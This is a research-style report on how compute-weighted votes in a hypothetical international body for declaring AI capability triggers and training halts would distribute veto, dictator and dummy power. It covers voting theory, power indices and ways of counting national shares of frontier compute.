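# Veto and dictator positions when votes on an AI halt trigger follow shares of frontier compute

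## What a trigger vote is and why its votes might follow compute

A capability trigger is an AI ability that states name in an agreement, along with the response they will take if it appears. One such response is a conditional halt, which stops frontier AI training (the training of the most capable models) only once someone declares that the trigger has been reached. A government that would refuse to stop today might still promise to stop later if AI systems turn out to have a particular dangerous ability.

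Someone then has to judge whether AI systems have the abilities that the trigger names. An agreement could avoid that judgement by naming a quantity instead, such as the amount of computation used to train one model, and regulators often do this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that tying rules to capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, so they use computation as a proxy. A capability trigger targets the danger directly but is harder to measure, because test results need interpretation and the people who interpret them have a stake in the outcome. The agreement therefore needs a trigger body, an international body whose members vote on whether AI has reached the trigger.

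Suppose the trigger is an AI system that can produce a more capable successor without human researchers. A company in one member country reports that its new model completes most of the steps. The trigger body's technical staff repeat the tests, and the model finishes the whole job in four attempts out of ten. One delegation proposes a motion that AI has reached the trigger. If the motion passes, every member must stop training runs above an agreed size within thirty days; otherwise, training continues. Some delegations will think four out of ten is enough and others will not, and further measurement may never resolve the disagreement, so the outcome depends on how the body counts votes.

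This report examines a hypothetical rule that gives each country votes equal to its share of the world's frontier training compute, the computing capacity that trains or could train the most capable AI models. By one count, the United States holds about 72% of that capacity, which is why the counting rule matters so much.

### Weight, quota and coalition

A member's weight is the percentage of all votes it holds. The quota is the percentage of all votes, not just votes cast, that a proposal needs to pass, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A coalition is any set of members voting the same way, and it wins if their weights add up to at least the quota.

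In a body whose members A, B and C have weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, no member wins alone at any quota above 45%, and all three together always win. The quota therefore determines only which pairs can win.

| Coalition | Combined weight | Quota 51% | Quota 60% | Quota 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | wins | wins | wins |
| A and C | 65% | wins | wins | loses |
| B and C | 55% | wins | loses | loses |

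At a quota of 51%, any two members can win, so A's 45% gives it no more power than C's 20% gives C. At 60%, B and C can no longer pass anything without A, although the weights are the same. At 80%, A and B together have exactly enough votes to win, but if the rule required "more than" 80%, they would also need C. A member's power therefore depends on the quota and on how the other members share the remaining votes, as well as on its own weight.

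### Unanimity, equal votes and weights

Governments have mostly chosen among three families of rules: unanimity, a majority of equal votes, and weighted votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) traces how each arose. (Its author calls it a rough research note and took much of it from conversations with language models, so the details deserve some caution.)

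Early international organisations required unanimity because governments held that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved to majority voting because unanimity was impractical for them. Governments gave up the right to block fairly readily, since the unions had narrow tasks and tended to be run by experts rather than diplomats. Weighted voting came into use after the First World War in organisations that managed trade in a commodity, where a member's votes depended on its exports or imports. The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also chose weighted voting at the end of the Second World War, while most of the rest of the UN system gave members equal votes. By Forethought's figures, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations in the postwar period used majority voting,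 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, though many use different rules for different organs and subjects.

Posner and Sykes, two legal scholars whose 2014 paper is summarised by Forethought, describe the choice of a required majority as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. A higher requirement raises decision costs because more states must agree, but lowers exploitation costs because fewer states can be outvoted. Both would be severe for a trigger body. A halt has to come before a dangerous ability spreads, so a slow decision may come too late. But a requirement low enough to allow quick decisions may let a majority order a handful of countries to shut down a large industry.

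Unanimity looks like the worst rule for a trigger vote, since the government whose own company built the model could block any declaration. But security bodies often use it. NATO decides unanimously, and Blake and Payton, in a data set of about 300 organisations that Forethought cites, found that security bodies were more likely than others to require everyone's consent. A trigger body would also deal with security, so its founders might well start from unanimity and need persuading to give it up.

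The case for one state, one vote is stronger than the balance of computing power would suggest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, argues in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that a few places may develop the models while the risks can travel anywhere. A country with no data centres can still lose its banking system to an AI-driven attack. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the same summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. If votes should follow exposure to harm, equal votes (or votes by population) match that exposure much better than votes by compute.

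### The case for counting compute

The argument for weighting votes by compute starts from the uneven losses a halt would cause. A halt would idle expensive machines in a few countries, and their companies would lose revenue and perhaps their lead. A country without frontier compute would forgo some future benefits but would have no frontier machines to switch off, so it could vote for a halt with little immediate loss. With equal votes, a majority of such countries could impose the larger losses on a minority.

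The same few governments would also have to carry out the halt, because the data centres are on their territory and the developers are subject to their courts. If the trigger body declares a halt and the main holders of compute reject the finding, training continues. Votes that follow compute at least make it likely that the governments that must carry out a declared halt support it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a similar difficulty. According to Forethought, it can report a breach to the UN Security Council but has no authority to act on its own findings.

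Voting rules also affect which states join, and the historical record is most useful on this question. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, gave groups of states with different interests separate chambers in its council in 1994. The United States wanted weighted votes and, according to Forethought, stayed out when it did not get them. Western governments did join the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, on equal votes, but it was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could leave easily. Powerful states also accept equal votes in the UN General Assembly, after making sure that its resolutions would not bind them. These cases suggest that large states tolerate equal votes where a vote cannot do them much harm, whereas a vote to stop frontier training could do them a great deal.

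American conduct in 2026 fits the pattern. In February the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which studies evidence and cannot issue orders. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. The American delegate said that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. In November a UN committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. Russia had proposed the text, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The United States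 had one vote in the committee, like every other member, and it is hard to imagine an American government accepting a binding halt on those terms.

Compute also has practical appeal as a basis for allocating votes. Forethought attributes the early success of weighted voting in commodity organisations to their narrow functions and an easily defined criterion. Frontier training is somewhat similar because, as Belfield points out, it relies on huge, visible infrastructure and on chips from a concentrated supply chain. Chips could therefore at least conceivably be counted, unlike "AI power".

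The commodity precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because those organisations gave votes to importers as well as exporters, and many also required a majority on each side. Weighting votes by compute would give almost no say to countries that live with frontier AI but don't produce it. The lending banks are also an imperfect precedent. Their members earn votes largely by putting money into a common fund, whereas compute is not a contribution to the trigger body. The body would restrain compute, yet a country could gain votes by building more of it. Forethought's author tentatively thinks weighted voting is workable among Western allies, but acknowledges that governments may accept weights only in lending institutions, or only where members make substantial financial contributions.

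Weighted voting also has political drawbacks. Developing countries campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s, and still complain that they are underrepresented at the IMF and the World Bank. Forethought lists lower compliance among the drawbacks of weighted rules, which matters if a halt needs the help of smaller states to stop developers from moving their machines abroad. Some bodies with a mixed membership do use weighted votes. ITER, the international fusion project, includes China, India, Russia and the United States, and gives Europe about 45.6% of the votes and each of the other six members 9.1%. But decisions on the budget, new members and amendments, which states guard most closely, require unanimity instead of a weighted vote.

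### Institutions in December 2026

No international body appears to have the authority to declare a capability trigger and so start a halt. The United States and China, the two countries with most at stake, have agreed to something much smaller, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They announced both in September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the formal round due that month took place.

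Even the incident channel lacks a threshold. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. That agreement would loosely resemble a capability trigger, but the response would be a telephone call. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent also said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement from the talks includes this and that Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

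The closest diplomatic proposal to a trigger body comes from Finland and Norway, whose leaders launched a call on 21 September asking UN members to explore founding a new institution. It could write common standards, help with verification, and convene governments once AI passes certain capability thresholds, though convening governments falls short of giving them a binding vote. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 who first endorsed it. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

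Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's 35-member board has 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, but each member has one vote. A body on that model would favour the leading AI states by giving them seats, but would not give their votes extra weight.

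Other initiatives are further from a trigger vote. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Gill has said that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, but its foreign minister thinks it is too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In July, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). That aim does not by itself include a power to stop anyone's training.

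A proposal for compute-weighted trigger votes may have been published, but the nearest well-developed plans distribute control in other ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) places a halt under an executive council that starts with the United States and China. A 2026 plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" is modelled on a satellite organisation whose members voted by investment. Belfield proposes an international AI agency and a chip agreement that would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The incentive to join is access to chips, which could work well on countries that have to import them. It offers much less to the United States, whose chip export controls the agreement would build on. A larger share of the votes may be one of the few inducements left for a government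 in that position.

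## When a share of the votes makes a dictator, a veto player or a dummy

A government negotiating for 30% or 60% of the votes in a trigger body needs to know what that share would let it do. A dictator can pass any motion alone and block any motion. A veto player can block any motion but may need partners to pass one. A dummy's vote never changes the result. Short arithmetic tests show which members hold each position.

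In the derivations below, the weights sum to 1, s is the largest weight, and the quota q is greater than one half. Voting theorists write the quota first and the weights after it, so [67; 50, 26, 15, 9] describes a body with four members and a quota of 67.

### Deciding alone and blocking

The largest member can pass a motion alone if its weight s is at least the quota q. The other members hold 1 − s between them, so if 1 − s < q, they cannot pass anything without the largest member, even when they all agree. The largest member therefore has a veto if s > 1 − q. Aziz (2008) points out in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* that the same test works for any member. It takes one subtraction per member.

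A dictator has to pass both tests. Kurz (2018), in *The Power of the Largest Player*, proves that this is also enough: if a member can win alone and the others cannot win without it, all the others are dummies. With a quota above one half, the first test implies the second. If s ≥ q, then s is more than one half, the others hold less than one half, and they cannot reach q. This leaves three cases for the largest member:

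- If s ≥ q, it is a dictator.
- If 1 − q < s < q, it has a veto but needs at least one partner to pass a motion.
- If s ≤ 1 − q, it has neither power, and the others can outvote it if they all agree.

The difference between "at least" and "more than" affects vetoes too. A member with exactly one-third of the votes has a veto if a motion needs more than two-thirds, but not if it needs at least two-thirds.

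A member with at least half the votes has a veto at every quota above one half, because its share s is then greater than 1 − q. Raising the quota can stop a member with more than half the votes from deciding alone, but cannot take away its veto. A country with 72% of the votes, the American share in the count mentioned earlier, decides alone at any quota up to 72% and has a veto at any higher quota.

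Higher quotas also create new veto players, since any member with more than 1 − q of the votes can block. At 80%, any member with more than a fifth of the votes has a veto, and at 100% every member with any votes does. UN Security Council resolutions need nine votes out of fifteen and no objection from a permanent member. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, shows that, leaving abstentions aside, weights can reproduce this rule. Each of the five permanent members gets 7 votes, each of the ten others gets 1, and the quota is 39 out of 45. Without one permanent member, the rest have only 38. A permanent member therefore has a veto with less than 16% of the votes, because the quota is almost 87%.

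A member that can pass a motion alone is a dictator only if the others cannot pass one without it. At quotas of one half or less, they sometimes can. In the earlier body with weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, a quota of 40% would let the largest member pass a motion alone, but the other two could also pass one against its wishes. In general, a member can pass a motion alone without being a dictator if its weight is at least the quota q and at most 1 − q, which is impossible when q is above one half. Napel mentions parliamentary inquiries as a real case, since some parliaments let a minority set one up. A trigger body might also choose a low quota so that a minority could declare a danger.

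### Members whose vote never matters

Let q be the quota and w(i) the weight of member i. Member i's vote changes the outcome only when the other yes votes total at least q − w(i) but less than q. With a lower total, the motion fails even if i votes yes, and with a higher one, it passes without i. If no coalition of the other members has a total in that range, member i is a dummy.

In Aziz's equivalent test, a member is a dummy if it belongs to no minimal winning coalition, which is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences* shows that a dummy under a rule for passing motions is also a dummy under the corresponding rule for blocking them.

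To test whether a member is a dummy in a body of states, a computer can quickly check every coalition the other members can form. With n members there are 2^(n−1) such coalitions, or about half a million for twenty members. Aziz reports that finding dummies is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as membership grows, but this hardly matters for a body that small. Not every member has to be tested, because if one is a dummy, so is every member with the same weight or less. This follows because a larger member could replace a smaller one in any winning coalition without making it lose.

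The standard real example of a dummy, also used in *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences in the design of voting structures* (2014), is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community (EEC), the predecessor of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972 the EEC's Council of Ministers used the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. *Voting in the European Union* points out that Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because all their weights were even. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the four minimal winning coalitions: the three large states together, or any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands.

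*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) credits Brams and Affuso with probably the first academic demonstration that Luxembourg was a dummy under the six-member voting rule, published in 1976, after the rule had gone out of use. A dummy's voting record may not reveal that its vote has no effect. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, count 64 ways the six members can divide, and Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32 of them by luck alone.

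Mayer (2018) qualifies the textbook account in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*. The pure weighted rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the EEC's executive. Other weighted votes also needed the approval of four of the six states. France, Germany and Italy together had the required 12 votes but were only three states, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth. Every member also had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965.

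Luxembourg may also have had influence through its close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had always voted together, their bloc would have had five votes, and any three of the four resulting players could have passed a motion. If the bloc had settled its position by a simple majority of its five votes, any two of its members could have decided it, so Luxembourg would have had as much power within the bloc as Belgium.

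The EEC also had a rule much closer to votes by compute. Under Articles 200 and 203 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, votes on the Social Fund's budget roughly followed the members' contributions to the fund. France and Germany had 32 votes each, Italy 20, Belgium 8, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, and a decision needed 67. No coalition of the other five had exactly 66 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result and it was a dummy here too. France and Germany together needed any one of Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, while either without the other needed all three. Italy's 20 votes therefore gave it no more power than the Netherlands got from 7. Even when votes closely follow a measured quantity such as compute, power can be distributed very differently.

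When the EEC grew to nine members, Luxembourg received two of the 58 votes and the quota became 41, according to the amended Article 148 in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*. The four largest states together had 40 votes, one short of the quota, so Luxembourg could now tip the result. It had gained power even though its share of the votes had fallen from 5.9% to 3.4%. Felsenthal and Machover attribute such gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights. In a trigger body, the weights would change whenever a country built enough new data centres, so a member could become or stop being a dummy without anyone amending the agreement.

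### Two large members and everyone else

Luxembourg had no power under the pure weighted rule only because the quota and the other members' weights were all even, and a quota of 11 or 13 would have given it some. Two large members can make all the others dummies in a way that depends less on the exact quota. Let c be the second-largest weight and r the sum of all the weights below it, so that s + c + r = 1.

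The two largest members can pass a motion together if s + c ≥ q, which is the same as q ≤ 1 − r. The second-largest member has a veto if all the others together fall short of q, which means q > 1 − c. The largest member then has a veto too, since its weight is at least as great. If both conditions hold, a coalition wins exactly when it contains both large members, so nobody else's vote makes any difference.

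The converse also holds, provided that no member is a dictator. A dictator makes everyone else a dummy, including the second-largest member. Suppose everyone below the top two is a dummy. All the members together win, and removing dummies from a winning coalition cannot make it lose, so the top two must win by themselves. That gives q ≤ 1 − r. The largest member and the dummies together must lose, because otherwise the largest member would also win alone and would be a dictator. So s + r < q, which is the same as q > 1 − c.

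If no member is a dictator, every member but the two largest is a dummy exactly when q is above 1 − c and at most 1 − r. Such a quota exists only if c is greater than r, that is, if the second-largest member outweighs all the smaller ones combined. The range of quotas is c − r wide.

In a hypothetical body whose members hold 55%, 30%, 8%, 4% and 3% of the votes, c is 30% and r is 15%, so the three smallest members are dummies at quotas above 70% and up to 85%.

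| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | A (55%) | B (30%) | C (8%), D (4%), E (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | A | dictator | dummy | dummies |
| 60% | A, B; A, C; A, D, E | veto | can matter | can matter |
| 75% | A, B | veto | veto | dummies |
| 90% | A, B, C; A, B, D, E | veto | veto | can matter |
| 100% | all five | veto | veto | veto |

C, D and E lose all their power when the quota rises from 60% to 75%, although small members might expect a higher quota to protect them. Voting as a bloc would not help them at 75%, because their combined 15% cannot replace B's votes, and A and B do not need it. Luxembourg, by contrast, might have gained some power from a bloc with its neighbours.

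The two-giant case, with two veto players and a dummy, can be common in very small bodies. In *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) derived how often each pattern of power occurs among three members when every division of the votes is equally likely. By their formulas, a two-thirds quota produces a dictator in one-third of divisions and the two-giant case in another third. In the remaining third, the largest member has a veto and needs either of the others. At an 80% quota, the two-giant case accounts for 60% of divisions and dictators for 12%. Shares of compute are not random draws, and a real body would have more than three members, so these figures are weak evidence of how likely the two-giant case is in a trigger body.

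### Measuring power between the extremes

Many members are neither dictators nor dummies, and two veto players can differ in how easily they find partners. Power indices measure how often a member's vote is decisive.

The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition wins with the member and loses without it. The absolute index divides this count by 2^(n−1), the number of coalitions that contain the member. It equals the probability that the member's vote decides the result if every other member votes by tossing a fair coin. The normalised index instead divides the count by the total of all members' counts, so the members' indices sum to 1. Lionel Penrose proposed the absolute measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf independently reinvented the idea in 1965.

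The n members can join a coalition in n! possible orders. In each order, one member, the pivot, brings the vote total up to the quota. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is the pivot. Each losing coalition of k others that the member turns into a winning one adds k!(n − k − 1)!/n! to its index.

Kurz's example, [67; 50, 26, 15, 9], is a community association in which four property owners decide by a two-thirds majority. With the owners labelled A to D from most votes to fewest, the winning coalitions are AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is critical in all five. B is critical in AB, ABC and ABD, but not in ABCD, because ACD can win without B. C and D are critical only in ACD.

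| Owner | Weight | Critical coalitions | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Orders as pivot, out of 24 | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 62.5% | 50% | 14 | 58.3% |
| B | 26% | 3 | 37.5% | 30% | 6 | 25% |
| C | 15% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 2 | 8.3% |
| D | 9% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 2 | 8.3% |

A has a veto but cannot decide alone, and C has no more power than D, despite its larger share. The two indices give A different amounts of power because they model different situations. As Napel explains, the Banzhaf index suits a fixed proposal that voters accept or reject, while the Shapley–Shubik index suits a proposal that its supporters can change to win over the last member they need. A motion that AI has reached a trigger looks more like a fixed proposal. If delegations also bargained over when the halt starts or which training runs it covers, the Shapley–Shubik index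 would fit better.

Felsenthal and Machover warn that the normalised Banzhaf index can compare members only under the same rule, and that comparisons between rules need the absolute index. In Kurz's example, raising the quota to 75 makes A and B joint veto players and C and D dummies, because the two-giant range there runs from just above 74 to 76. A's normalised index stays at 50% even though its absolute index falls from 62.5% to 50%. B's absolute index rises from 37.5% to 50%, so the higher quota helps the second-largest owner at everyone else's expense.

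The sociologist James Coleman measured the ability of the whole body to act as the share of all 2^n coalitions that win. In Kurz's example, this share is 5 out of 16, or 31%, at a quota of 67, and 25% at a quota of 75. Boratyn and colleagues note that it cannot exceed one half when the quota is above one half, because a coalition and its opponents cannot both win. A body with a dictator reaches that maximum, so a high score does not mean that power is widely shared. Each veto player halves the number of coalitions that can win, since any coalition without that member loses. The two-giant case always scores 25%, and a ten-member body that requires unanimity scores less than 0.1%.

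Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the Security Council's original rules left it nearly unable to act and that enlargement reduced its ability to act further. He also cautioned that power under the rules is not a basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input to predictions. This caution is relevant to a trigger body because countries with large amounts of compute would all bear losses from a halt, so they would probably vote alike more often than if each tossed a coin.

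Kurz also asks how powerful the largest member can be without being a dictator. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the maximum is (n − 1)/n. A member that is not a dictator either cannot win alone, so it is never the pivot when it comes first, or has no veto, so it is never the pivot when it comes last. Either way, it is not the pivot in at least 1/n of the orders. For the normalised Banzhaf index, the maximum is (2^(n−1) − 1)/(2^(n−1) + n − 2).

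| Members | Highest Shapley–Shubik index of a non-dictator | Highest normalised Banzhaf index of a non-dictator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.996% |

In Kurz's example of a body that reaches these limits, the quota is exactly one half, so either the largest member alone or all the others together can win. With a quota above one half, a member reaches the same limits if it has a veto and can win with any one partner, however small. At a quota of 51, the 50% owner would be in that position, with a Shapley–Shubik index of 75% and a normalised Banzhaf index of 70%. A dominant country in a twenty-member trigger body could therefore lose the power to decide alone and still be the pivot in 95% of orders.

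Some other indices assign a dominant member very different values. The Public Good index, which counts only minimal winning coalitions, never gives a non-dictator more than 50%, and it gives the largest owner in Kurz's example 40%. The nucleolus, which Napel recommends for votes on how to divide a fixed sum, gives the same owner 100% because that owner is the only veto player. Kurz concludes that indices with no values between about one half and full power are unsuitable for comparing degrees of a large member's influence. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices have no such gap.

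## How national shares of frontier compute are counted

The American share of 72% comes from one of several possible counts. An agreement that ties votes to frontier training compute has to specify a unit, a date, and a rule for assigning chips to countries, since a chip may be in one country, belong to a company from another, and run models for a developer from a third. Depending on these choices, the American share in present-day data can range from about 66% to about 94%.

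### Chips by destination

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Epoch, a research institute that collects data on AI, published this estimate in October 2026. The estimate combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, so the Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

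This territorial count assigns chips to the country that receives them. It is also cumulative, so it changes more slowly than current purchases do. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the US share of new computing power at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Customs records show where a shipment arrived, which may not be where the chips now run. According to reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A trigger body that relied on import records would give Malaysia votes for some 50,000 processors that Nvidia did not find there.

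Epoch AI also keeps a list of individual clusters, which are groups of AI chips connected to work on one job. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the listed clusters and China had 15%. The list covers only a fraction of the world's capacity. In a 2026 note, the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. China's true share could still be lower than 15%, because the list also misses clusters in other countries.

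Choosing different entries from this list changes the national shares. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and performance figure, and puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%. The page is anonymous, so its figures deserve some caution.

The cluster list probably overstates the American share of all AI chips. The import figures imply that the cumulative American share in May 2025 was below 72%, and probably about two-thirds. But frontier training needs large clusters, so a good list of them would be closer to what a trigger body wants to count than a total that includes small groups of chips in ordinary data centres.

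### Chips, computing power and electricity

Most of these estimates use H100-equivalents, which express different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, according to its specifications, by the figure for an H100. Epoch warns that this doesn't fully reflect how useful a chip is in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds that memory, memory access speed, and software also matter a great deal.

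China's share depends heavily on whether chips or computing power are counted. According to Banyan Hill, China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of their computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. If American chips are as powerful on average as those in the remaining countries, the United States has about 66% of all chips by number, just short of two-thirds, and the rest of the world has about 16%.

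Measuring compute in gigawatts also raises China's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, puts the current Chinese share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, since Chinese chips need more power for the same work. An inspector could probably check a data centre's power supply more easily than the specifications of every chip inside. But counting by power would give a country more votes for running inefficient machines.

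No fixed formula for counting compute will stay accurate for long. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in the usual unit grew only 2.6-fold. Members would have to revise the unit from time to time, and each revision would move votes between them.

### Votes for the host or for the owner

A country's companies may own far more or far less compute than its territory hosts. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw the same distinction across the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they track, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it is enough to show that a government controls it.

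Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has the best figures on chip ownership. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Epoch later estimated the five companies' share at 71%. xAI had about another 3% in its Memphis data centres, so American companies owned at least 74%. The true American share is higher because other American cloud companies own part of the remaining 21%.

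Epoch AI reaches these figures by estimating how many chips each maker has sold and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports. Most makers do not publish their sales, and Epoch acknowledges that its estimates are often significantly uncertain. Its estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is about 7% of the world total, which is more than Chinese companies' total on the same count.

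Stargate UAE, a planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, could be credited to different countries depending on whether compute is counted by host or by owner. It is a one-gigawatt project within a five-gigawatt campus. Epoch's cluster list gives its country as the United Arab Emirates and its owner as Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure venture. The ownership entry is also open to dispute, because the Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and run it with several American companies.

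Suppose the world has 30 gigawatts of AI data centres, roughly Europe 2031's figure for the start of 2026. Suppose the United States has 72% of this capacity, or 21.6 gigawatts, and the United Arab Emirates has none. The new capacity in Abu Dhabi belongs to American companies.

| New capacity in Abu Dhabi | Host votes: US | Host votes: UAE | Owner votes: US | Owner votes: UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
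| 1 gigawatt | 69.7% | 3.2% | 72.9% | 0% |
| 5 gigawatts | 61.7% | 14.3% | 76.0% | 0% |

With the full campus, the two rules differ by more than 14 percentage points, enough to take the American share from above two-thirds to below it. The difference will probably be smaller, because the developers do not plan to finish the campus until about 2030, and the world should have much more capacity by then. The whole campus would be only 1.3% of the roughly 373 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031. But the forecast also includes almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, or about 6% of the 2031 total. If American companies own many of those projects, the choice of rule could still shift several percent of the votes.

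There are reasonable arguments for counting compute by territory and for counting it by ownership. The host country can send inspectors into a data centre and cut off its electricity, so a halt depends on the host's cooperation. The owner's government can give the company orders and punish its executives, and the American government can also withhold replacement chips. Counting by territory would reward countries for attracting foreign data centres, including ones they could not have built themselves. Counting by ownership would reward countries for registering companies, regardless of who controls them. Megaspeed, for example, is registered in Singapore, but investigators are examining its chief executive's ties to China.

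The trigger body could divide the votes for such a data centre equally between host and owner. In the five-gigawatt case, that would give the United States about 69% and the Emirates 7%. This split is easy to calculate, but it is no better justified as a measure of control than either of the simpler rules.

### Installed capacity and training compute

Votes in the trigger body are meant to follow frontier training compute, but the counts so far include every AI chip, and many of those chips never train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to serving cloud customers, recommending videos and advertisements, running openly available models, and supporting work in fields such as biology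 and robotics.

The estimate starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that makers had sold by then. Chips take time to install, so only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which implies about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had over one million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain, because both companies also use their chips for other business, and the estimate is based on the assumption that roughly half of each company's chips go to its frontier laboratory.

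These developers also use their chips to answer users' requests, so the share that trains models is smaller still. Something similar seems to be true in China. In the second part of its study, ChinaTalk estimates how much computing China's AI industry needs, and allots about 128,000 H100-equivalents to dedicated training, less than 5% of an installed total of about 2.8 million. That total is very rough because it assumes that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, and changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000.

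Counting only the chips that currently train frontier models would best fit the purpose of a halt, but it would make the votes unstable. A company can switch chips from serving users to training, or rent them to another company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies are American, so that deal would not have changed any country's votes, but a similar deal across a border would. Governments could also ask companies to reclassify their chips shortly before a vote. Counting all chips able to train frontier models avoids these problems, but it also gives countries votes for chips used mostly for other work, such as recommending videos.

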